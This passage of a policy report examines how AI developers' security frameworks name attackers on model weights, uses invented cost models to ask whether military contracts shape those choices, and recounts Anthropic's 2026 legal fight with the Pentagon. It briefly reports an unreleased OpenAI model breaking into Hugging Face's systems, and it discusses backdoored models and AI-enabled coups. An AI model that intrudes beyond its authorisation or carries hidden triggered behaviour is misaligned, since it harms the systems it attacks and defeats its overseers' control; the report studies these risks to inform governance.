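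OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, three months after it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The framework is meant to satisfy California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices, and the European Union's code of practice for AI. It describes encryption, access logs and approval by several people as protections for unreleased weights. It refers to "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise" but doesn't identify likely attackers. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to identify them, because the law covers how a developer secures unreleased weights against "internal or external parties" but does not define those parties. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

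OpenAI tightened its security after the contracts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company had strengthened protection and encryption of its model weights and isolated its testing environments while developing its Astra model. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "critical". Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

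A developer can sell to the military and tighten security around its model weights in the same year. OpenAI said it tightened security because its models were becoming more capable, and the new encryption should make theft harder for any intruder. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's April 2026 plan for cyber defense, is equally general about outsiders and opens with a warning about "state-backed cyber activity".

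### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to describe its security goals. In the February and September 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it recommended protection between SL2 and SL4, depending on the dangerous capability. Those levels apply to both American and foreign attackers.

xAI chose a lower and simpler standard. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it described security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. This leaves out every government. xAI had proposed the same standard in a draft that February, five months before its Pentagon award, so the award did not cause the omission.

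The table shows how the developers described intruders in the main versions of their documents. "By implication" means that the wording includes or excludes the United States without naming it.

| Date | Developer | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | US government as intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Non-state attackers; some defense against states | No list | Not mentioned |
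| December 2023 | OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Criminals, corporate spies, most insiders, untargeted state programs | Targeted state programs; highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders | Excluded by implication |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | "External and internal adversaries" | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | As in 2024, but only insiders without access to weights | Also all state-compromised insiders and anyone with access to weights | Excluded by implication |
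| August 2025 | xAI | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication | Excluded by implication |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Attackers that SL2 to SL4 would stop | Stronger operations | Not mentioned |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Up to "top-tier states", as an industry goal | Actors bound by a credible safety regime | Included by implication |

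### Which states appear in the threat-intelligence reports?

The developers name countries much more readily when they report misuse of their products. OpenAI published its first such report with Microsoft in February 2024. It described five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations.

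OpenAI has named an attacker based in a US ally at least once. In May 2024, it reported covert influence campaigns from Russia, China and Iran, and another by Stoic, a commercial company in Israel. OpenAI blamed the company, not the Israeli government.

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), the most suggestive of these reports, discusses only Iran, China, North Korea and Russia in detail, although Google had seen government-backed groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini. Iran and China accounted for the most use, which is a good reason to concentrate on them but doesn't explain why Google left most of the other countries unnamed.

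None of these four reports describes an operation by a US agency, possibly because American agencies use other tools or hide their accounts well. The agencies are also legitimate customers, and a developer would not normally report a customer's authorized work as abuse. Anthropic couldn't have reported on classified uses of Claude because it couldn't see them. A developer might also have found an American operation and kept quiet, as cybersecurity firms have sometimes been accused of doing.

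The pattern was in place by February 2024, before OpenAI or Anthropic had announced a military sale. The reports also cover people who misuse a product through an account. An attempt to steal weights is different, and a developer might handle it much more discreetly.

### Fear of a government that abuses its power

Anthropic has warned about the danger of governments, including democratic ones, in documents that are not about security. Amodei, its chief executive, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, while the company was still a Pentagon supplier. The essay considers who might use powerful AI to seize or entrench power. Amodei was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also discussed democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies with large data centers, and AI companies themselves. He wanted democracies to have AI for their defense,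 but with firm limits on how they used it, and he regarded domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as unacceptable.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published the same month, describes the values and behavior that Anthropic tries to train into Claude. These include refusing to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

That protection may not extend to the military's models. Anthropic wrote that the constitution covers its mainline, general-access models, and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security customers, is not a general-access model. Anthropic may have trained it on much of the same material, but the constitution doesn't require that.

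Neither document goes as far as listing the US government as an intruder. Suppose Fernhill AI, the invented developer, delivers a model to an American agency under a contract that forbids domestic surveillance, and the agency then uses the model to track Americans with purchased location data. The agency has misused the model without breaking into anything, so better security at Fernhill's data centers would not have stopped it. Fernhill's possible defenses are the contract, the refusals it trained into the model, and whatever monitoring the agency allows.

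Now suppose the agency secretly copies Fernhill's next model from those data centers. The contract's usage limits help little in practice, because Fernhill doesn't know the agency has the model. The model's refusals help only until someone retrains the weights to remove them. Fernhill needed strict control over access to the weights and a good chance of noticing a large transfer.

A developer could reasonably think officials are likely to stretch the terms of a contract but very unlikely to steal from an American company. But if Fernhill believes that its government would do serious harm with an unrestricted model, it also has a reason to stop that government from stealing one. Anthropic's constitution comes close to this argument. It says Claude should stop helping if there is strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, with no exception for an American thief. Anthropic does not,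 however, make the argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where states matter because of weapons and the balance of power between countries.

The essay is also evidence against a simple theory that defense contracts silence developers. Amodei included democracies among the possible abusers of AI while the Pentagon was paying his company. He may have found that easier than naming the NSA as a likely attacker, because the essay made a general argument about political power and accused no agency.

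### What can a before-and-after comparison show?

The comparison makes it fairly clear that the developers did not stop naming the US government as an intruder once the Pentagon became a customer, because they had never named it. But a contract could also discourage a company from adding something it would otherwise have written, and the published versions would look the same in that case.

It is also unclear when the period before the contracts ended. According to Poulson, Anthropic was working with the CIA in late 2023, about a year before its first announced military sale. If that relationship counts, only the first Responsible Scaling Policy clearly belongs to the earlier period. OpenAI's December 2023 framework is a better baseline because the company still banned military use at the time, although Microsoft was already reselling OpenAI's software to government customers.

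There is no good control group for testing whether the contracts changed what developers wrote about attackers. The Pentagon gave awards to all four developers within a month of one another in 2025, and no comparable American company went without one. Over the same years, the models became far more capable, California passed SB 53, and foreign spying on AI companies became a bigger political issue. Any of these could also have changed what the developers wrote.

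Anthropic excluded more state-linked insiders from its threat model shortly before its Pentagon award, and recommended defenses against top-tier states just as the relationship was breaking down. With so few cases, this timing is weak evidence that the contract made the company timid about states. Anthropic already aimed to resist states before the breakdown. Its May 2025 policy, written while it was working toward the award, said that more dangerous models would need security against "model-weight theft by state-level adversaries".

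Published wording is weak evidence about security in any case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic, the most specific of the four about attackers, only 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its containment measures, and found that its policy offered only a vague estimate of the resources required. Anthropic promised in the policy to resist organized criminals, but did not specify how well it would do so.

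Contracts could also affect more directly what a developer publishes. Anthropic now issues Risk Reports on its threat models and safeguards every three to six months. It may remove material from the public versions to comply with national security restrictions or contractual obligations to third parties. Outside reviewers who see the fuller text are not allowed to reveal national security matters either. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect national security. There is no sign that Anthropic has used these rules to hide a passage about American agencies, and it has promised to disclose that each redaction exists. But the reason it gives may be too general to show what kind of attacker the missing passage concerned.

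The developers' internal threat models would be much better evidence than their published documents, especially dated versions from before and after the first contract. If an early draft named the United States as an attacker and sales staff or a government customer then edited it, that would show an effect that the published documents cannot. If the internal versions had always included American agencies, that would be evidence against such an effect, and the public silence would have little to do with how the companies defend themselves.

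## Does selling to the military give a developer more or less reason to defend against its government?

A developer that sells to the Pentagon could lose business by offending the government, and the sale may give agencies enough access that they no longer need to steal anything. It also makes the developer a more attractive target for foreign spies and can help pay for stronger security. Most security measures work against any intruder, so these pressures matter most for the few measures aimed specifically at the developer's own government, and for what the developer says in public.

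### Why a contract could weaken a developer's defenses

Once a developer has a government contract, it has business to lose, so its executives have to consider how each security measure will look to the customer. The Pentagon probably wouldn't object to better encryption or stricter access rules, since it wants its suppliers to keep out foreign spies. But it might well object to a rule barring employees with security clearances from handling unreleased model weights, because that would treat the government as a threat.

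Defense work also leads developers to hire former officials and people with clearances. They know how state hackers operate, but they may see their old agency as an ally. Anyone whose job requires a clearance depends on the government to keep that job. There is no public evidence that such ties have changed a developer's threat model.

Dependence on the government's help could matter as much as revenue. Gekker and colleagues point out that companies without properly vetted staff can't bid on classified contracts or receive classified intelligence about threats. A developer that lost its government work might therefore also stop receiving warnings about Chinese or Russian operations. Ladish notes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that hiring laws limit what a private employer can ask job applicants, so companies also look to the government for help with screening.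 Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

Finally, a contract that gives an agency its own copy of a model may remove much of the agency's motive to break into the developer's systems, at least until the developer has a newer model.

### Why a contract could strengthen them

Government use makes a model more valuable to foreign spies. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the example of North Korea learning that US agencies use AI agents to speed up their paperwork, which would give it a strong incentive to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger activates. Spies may also attack a supplier to reach its partners. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by breaking into some of the less secure companies on the project and using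 that access to get into others. Both dangers give a defense supplier more reason to harden its systems.

Government money could make this hardening affordable. Ladish guessed that SL5, RAND's highest security level, would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He expected ordinary commercial incentives to get companies only to SL3 or perhaps SL4. If only one company paid for SL5, it would fall behind its competitors. Gekker and colleagues suggest direct funding, tax incentives and commitments to buy from companies that reach a verified security level. Federal security rules also add some pressure, though those now in force mainly protect the government's own data.

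Working with intelligence agencies also teaches a developer what those agencies can do. Ladish notes that most targets on leaked NSA lists have never appeared in public reports of hacking, which suggests that victims rarely notice. An employee who has seen such operations from the inside may take the danger more seriously than colleagues, even if secrecy rules prevent the employee from explaining why.

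Other customers may also give a developer more reason to defend against its government. Gekker and colleagues report that businesses and governments increasingly want strong guarantees before they trust an AI system with sensitive work, and that regulated industries often want assurance that the provider's own staff can't read their data. A system that keeps employees out also protects against an agency that recruits one of them. Foreign customers may particularly want that protection.

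### A simple model of hardening

A short calculation can combine these effects. On purely financial grounds, a developer should harden if p·r·L is greater than c + q·R, where:

- p is the yearly chance that its government makes an attempt that would succeed without the new defenses
- r is the share of those attempts that the new defenses would stop
- L is the developer's loss from a successful theft
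- c is the yearly cost of the defenses
- q is the yearly chance that hardening costs the developer its government business
- R is the value of that business

Fernhill AI and the numbers in this example are invented. If p is 1%, r is 0.5 and L is $10 billion, hardening prevents an expected loss of $50 million a year. If c is $20 million, q is 2% and R is $1 billion, the expected cost of hardening is $20 million plus 2% of $1 billion, or $40 million. Fernhill should therefore harden, but the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost by only $10 million.

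Before Fernhill had any government business, R was zero and hardening cost $20 million. The sale doubled that cost to $40 million. If the sale also gave agencies enough access to halve p, the benefit of hardening would drop to $25 million, which is less than it would cost.

That changes once the calculation includes foreign attackers. Suppose there is also a 2% yearly chance of a foreign attempt, and the same defenses would stop half of those attempts. The defenses would then be worth another $100 million a year, and Fernhill should harden even if it is certain that its own government will never attack. Military work probably attracts more foreign spies, so the sale gives Fernhill more reason to defend against them. Its view of its own government would decide only whether to buy defenses that do little against anyone else.

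The value of L is debatable. An American agency wouldn't sell Fernhill's model to Fernhill's customers, and the theft might never become public, so the commercial loss could be far smaller than if a foreign competitor took the weights. The worst harm might be unlawful surveillance, which would mostly affect people outside the company. A company that worries about misuse would include that harm in L and could reach a much higher figure than a purely commercial company, which would leave it out.

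There is even less evidence about p. No American agency is known to have stolen AI weights, but this is only weak evidence that p is close to zero, because victims rarely detect such operations. The model also leaves out court orders, which hardening can't stop.

### Naming the government is a separate decision

Suppose that publicly naming the US government as a potential intruder would be worth $10 million a year to Fernhill but carry a 20% chance of losing its $1 billion in government business. The expected loss is $200 million, so Fernhill should harden its systems without publicly naming the government.

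The $10 million could come from better security. If Fernhill named the threat openly, its staff might take it more seriously and outside experts could check its assumptions. If this stopped another tenth of the government's attempts, the benefit would be 1% × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $10 million. The table varies the loss from a theft and the chance of losing the government's business, keeps the other invented numbers the same, and leaves out foreign attackers.

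| Decision | Loss from theft | Chance of losing the business | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harden | $10 billion | 2% | $50 million | $40 million | Harden |
| Harden | $10 billion | 5% | $50 million | $70 million | Don't harden |
| Harden | $5 billion | 2% | $25 million | $40 million | Don't harden |
| Harden | $5 billion | 0% | $25 million | $20 million | Harden |
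| Name | $10 billion | 20% | $10 million | $200 million | Stay silent |
| Name | $10 billion | 0.5% | $10 million | $5 million | Name |
| Name | $300 billion | 20% | $300 million | $200 million | Name |

Hardening is no longer worth the cost if q rises above 3% or L falls below $8 billion. Naming becomes worth the cost if the chance of losing the business falls below 1% or L rises above $200 billion.

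The 2% and 20% are guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. It seems reasonable to assume that naming is riskier than hardening, because a customer can read a public statement but may never learn why a company changed its access rules.

### Which defenses need a trustworthy government?

Defenses that depend on help from the home government are much less useful if that government is the intruder.

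| Defense | Depends on the home government? | Use against an American intruder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | No | Leaves fewer employees to recruit or pressure | The remaining employees become more important targets |
| Two-person approval | No | One recruited employee can't copy the weights alone | Executives may be able to override it |
| Confidential computing | Mostly no | Hides the weights from whoever runs the computer | Relies on the chip maker and on whoever holds the keys |
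| Security clearances | Yes | Little | The government investigates the staff and can withdraw clearances |
| Classified warnings | Yes | Little | The agency chooses what to share |
| Government audits and test attacks | Yes | Can find real weaknesses | The agency learns about them too |

Confidential computing is especially relevant to a defense supplier because it protects weights on a machine that someone else owns. The processor sets aside an isolated area and encrypts its memory. It then produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code is running there. The developer's system checks the attestation and releases the key to the weights only if the code is the approved version. The machine's administrator would see only encrypted data. Gekker and colleagues say this could let developers run models on hardware they don't own while keeping control of the weights.

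This would be harder to arrange on a classified network, because a machine that can't reach the internet can't get a key from the developer's servers. The key system would have to be inside the network, in a building the customer controls. Gekker and colleagues also warn that current confidential computing was not designed to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. They propose a sealed hardware module that would store the weights and run the model without letting them out, but expect it to take several years.

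The developer also has to trust the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the Clipper chip, which the NSA developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages once they had established their authority to. It argues that designers can build protections against government misuse into hardware. But a developer using American chips would have to consider whether the manufacturer could weaken those protections at the government's request.

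Two-person approval works only if the two people judge independently. That could become a problem as developers hand more of their work to AI agents. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, so an attacker who deceives the agent making a request might also deceive the one approving it.

Security clearances can do a lot to prevent foreign recruitment. The investigation goes well beyond a commercial background check, and lying during it can be a crime. But it looks for people whom a foreign service might control, and an American agency seeking an insider would not show up as a foreign contact. Vetting by the US government can also help foreign intruders, who can steal the records. Ladish recounts how Chinese hackers stole about 22 million personnel records from the US government, including information they could use for blackmail.

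Government testing involves a similar trade-off. Gekker and colleagues suggest that government teams attack developers' systems in realistic exercises, perhaps almost continuously. They cite as one model the US nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. Inspectors like these could find problems that a private firm would miss, but they would also learn the developer's current defenses in detail. The developer could limit the risk by fixing each weakness quickly, changing any passwords it had shared and hiring a private firm to test the repairs. But it would have little protection against a weakness that the government found and didn't report.

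### What do security experts want most?

The importance scores in Gekker and colleagues' agenda came from 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The national deterrence strategy scored highest (46.89), followed by sharing threat intelligence with AI developers (46.75), rules for what AI agents may do (46.00) and confidential computing (42.73).

The exact order matters less than it seems, because the averages depend mostly on how many participants gave the top mark. Participants gave marks from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted a 5 to 100 but a 4 to only 10. Participants also disagreed much more about the deterrence strategy than about intelligence sharing.

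The final agenda has 18 priority areas. By a rough count, four rely heavily on the government as a trusted partner: deterrence, public-private partnerships, government background checks and information sharing. Another three, auditing, security standards and incident response, rely on it for part of the work. The other 11, including confidential computing, the sealed hardware module and mathematical proofs that software can't leak more than a set amount of data, could mostly go ahead without such trust. Some areas could be classified differently. AI companies could share information among themselves, for example, though the highly rated proposal was for the government to share intelligence with them.

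None of the 18 areas is specifically about an intrusion by the home government. The experts may have judged it unlikely, or less urgent than Chinese espionage. The group was small, and some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments and could benefit from more auditing.

### The case for a security partnership

Those who favor a partnership argue that a private company can't keep out a determined state by itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that security against such a state "will only be possible with government help". Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who thought that, even after a complete private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights of a human-level AI if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government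 project would bring the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner's proposed measures include isolated data centers with military-grade protection, intense vetting of staff and constant test attacks by the NSA.

A single expert's estimate is weak evidence, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it. Aschenbrenner argues that a company might reject a security measure that slows its research by 10% because it fears losing to competitors, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted it. Gekker and colleagues similarly think companies will spend too little on SL5 unless the government shares the cost or sets a common requirement, since much of the benefit goes to the public. They expect SL5 to take at least five years even with government support, compared with two or three years for SL4 through private investment.

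Governments also have powers that companies lack. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) mentions governments' expertise in protecting buildings, vetting people and running counterintelligence investigations. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes reserving the strictest treatment for the most dangerous models: government-audited data centers, cleared staff and a new classification system that makes the models state secrets. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, still considers this control justified and describes the spending as a joint investment.

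Ladish's argument for government testers seems the hardest to answer. A company can't tell whether it could stop a top state attacker unless someone with similar skills tries to get in, and private testers can't legally plant spies among its employees or threaten its suppliers. Ladish thinks governments have the best attackers but not the best defenders, since hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI too. Ladish would combine governments' skills with those of engineers at technology companies.

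These proposals all focus mainly on foreign states. Aschenbrenner names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Banerjee and Aarne, who also want US intelligence teams to test developers' security, open with an imagined Chinese operation in 2028. If China is by far the more likely thief, a developer could reasonably accept some exposure to American agencies in return for better protection. In Fernhill's case, halving a 2% foreign risk would be worth more than avoiding a small increase in a 1% domestic risk, if the losses were similar.

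### The concern about concentrated power

The losses might differ depending on who misuses the model. A foreign state could use a stolen model against the United States, but US officials already command an army and a police force and could use the model to escape the limits on their own power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI projects. Today, anyone seizing power needs many soldiers and civil servants to cooperate. If AI could do their jobs, a leader might need only AI systems that obeyed that leader.

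Forethought, a research organization, considers scenarios involving AI that far exceeds what existed in 2025 and surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking. In the scenario most relevant to a security planner, officials or executives demand exclusive access to the best models on security grounds. A partnership designed to keep China out could give them the justification and the means to get it.

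The two sides disagree most clearly about centralization. Ladish sees a security advantage in having fewer AI projects, because each one gives attackers another way in. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single central project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates a US national project as low risk for misuse by outsiders but high risk for lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but they illustrate how a plan can reduce the risk of theft while increasing the risk of abuse by the project's owners.

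Ladish shares some of this concern and is "quite worried" about a government having exclusive control of such a powerful technology. Zelikow and colleagues would rather have companies join a partnership willingly than rely on nationalization or blunt coercion. But they note that the Defense Production Act gives the president power to make companies take part and broad authority to obtain information about their work. A developer that joined voluntarily might not be free to leave.

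Forethought recommends more government oversight of AI projects, along with limits on what any one leader can do. It advises developers to share their capabilities with several independent groups, include in their government contracts rules against helping with coups, and build security that even senior executives can't bypass. Such security would also help against an agency that had persuaded or pressured an executive to hand over the model weights. A developer could present it as ordinary protection against insiders, without naming any government, and still accept the NSA's help against foreign hackers.

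## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. Within a week the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation in August and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

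The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use a model it already had. Neither ruling depended on whether the government might break into Anthropic's systems, so the case is only indirect evidence about threat models. It shows how one military customer treated a supplier that tried to limit how its model was used.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders any-lawful-use terms in the Pentagon's AI contracts |
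| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term |
| February 26 | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Donald Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the designations |
| March 5 or 6 | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in both courts |
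| March 26 | Lin temporarily blocks the measures challenged in her court |
| April 8 | The appeals court declines to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial terms, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks without a human decision. The D.C. Circuit explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Claude could in principle identify a military target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met,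 and launch the weapon.

For about two years the Pentagon recorded no security concern about these limits. While they were in force, one of its agencies vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The disagreement began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them.

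Anthropic had partly technical reasons for keeping the last two restrictions. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous attacks, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also thought that AI enabled surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote in January that the proposals came from understanding how the models behave and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise.

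Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping the two limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its moral and policy judgments. The moral objection gave that argument support that a purely technical one would not have.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth's order of January 9 required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, which turned a negotiation over one platform into a general policy. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, kept exchanging emails and draft wording. Lin later described the private talks as consistently respectful. The two sides were less friendly in public. Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI in January and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February, while news reports quoted Hegseth as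 saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was insecure. The government did not dispute her account.

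Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. They are less inconsistent than that, because an official could sincerely believe both that the military depended on Claude and that this dependence was dangerous, and might then want either to control the supplier or to get rid of it. It is harder to believe that Hegseth feared deliberate sabotage, because forcing a saboteur to keep supplying the military would make the problem worse.

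The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's limits on military use were contractual, so an order under the act might have removed them without any change to the model, but the order alone would not have removed the refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. During the negotiations, he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

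Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, apparently before the deadline had passed. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a defense contractor from using Claude even to answer its civilian customers' questions.

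### Designations under two statutes

Hegseth made the formal supply chain risk determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. One relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress enacted in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack, and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the 2018 act as rarely used and points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. According to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, the government had previously reserved the label for foreign companies such as Huawei.

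The statutes look alike, but small differences in wording largely decided the two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
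| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required, unless national security is urgently at stake |
| Where Anthropic sued | District court | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review the action |
| Outcome | Struck down | Upheld |

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. The district court dates this order March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives March 6. The order also applied to defense companies' contracts with the Pentagon. When the 180 days ended in early September, some classified work still ran on Claude. Lin's March injunction may have contributed to the delay.

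Negotiations had not quite ended when the designations took effect. On March 2, Michael signed a memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Michael's reasons and Anthropic's answers

Michael's four-page memorandum was the only analysis behind the § 3252 designation, and the D.C. Circuit drew on it heavily when describing the Pentagon's reasons. Michael wrote that the problem had begun as a manageable business negotiation. He said the risk grew as Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations, criticized the Pentagon in the press, and questioned a military use of Claude.

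| Michael's reason | Anthropic's answer, or what the court record shows |
|---|---|
| Limits stricter than the law would give Anthropic an "operational veto" | The two limits had applied throughout its military work, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers |
| Anthropic wanted to approve operations | The record shows only the usage limits. Michael later said that Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception |
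| Anthropic became hostile in the press during private talks | It was explaining its position on a question of public importance |
| An executive questioned Claude's use in a real operation | This was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that Anthropic had no objection |
| Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior | It cannot reach a deployed model, and the Pentagon tests each new version |

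The episode involving a real operation apparently concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology. Michael did not name the executive or identify any step Anthropic took to stop the operation. Still, the episode is the closest thing in the record to practical evidence for his fear, since a commander who heard about it might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would object again at a worse moment.

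Michael's technical claims held up worst. The government dropped the kill-switch argument in court and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left distrust of the company as the only reason to treat Anthropic differently from its competitors.

### The supplier as the attacker

The Pentagon had now formally listed an American AI developer as the source of the danger, and not just as a route for someone else's attack. Written in the same form as Fernhill's threat model, its position was roughly this:

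- Asset: military systems and the operations that depend on them.
- Attacker: Anthropic.
- Abilities: training restrictions or hidden behavior into the next version of Claude.
- Left out: other developers that could do the same thing.

The Pentagon named Anthropic as a threat within days of asking it for more access. No leading developer has publicly said anything like this about the US government. The Pentagon kept using Claude during the phase-out, and other parts of the government then sought Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. A customer can evidently name a business partner as a threat and keep dealing with it, at least when the customer is the more powerful of the two.

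### Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On free speech, she required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could then avoid liability by proving that it would have done the same thing without that speech.

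Lin relied mainly on what officials had written. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum complained repeatedly about the company's public statements. The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because Anthropic had worked under the same two limits for two years, and the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

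She also used the government's technical argument against it. Government lawyers had said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing would not have removed the supposed danger, and Anthropic's refusal to sign could not fully explain the designation.

Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, that a company openly insisting on a contract term is not behaving like a saboteur, and that being "too arrogant or difficult to 'trust'" does not make it an adversary. She also found procedural faults. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it instead.

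On the Fifth Amendment claim, which concerned fair procedure, Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. With that chance, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief about a back door.

Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government's lawyers had conceded that no statute authorized the order to contractors. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against several agencies that had taken no final action.

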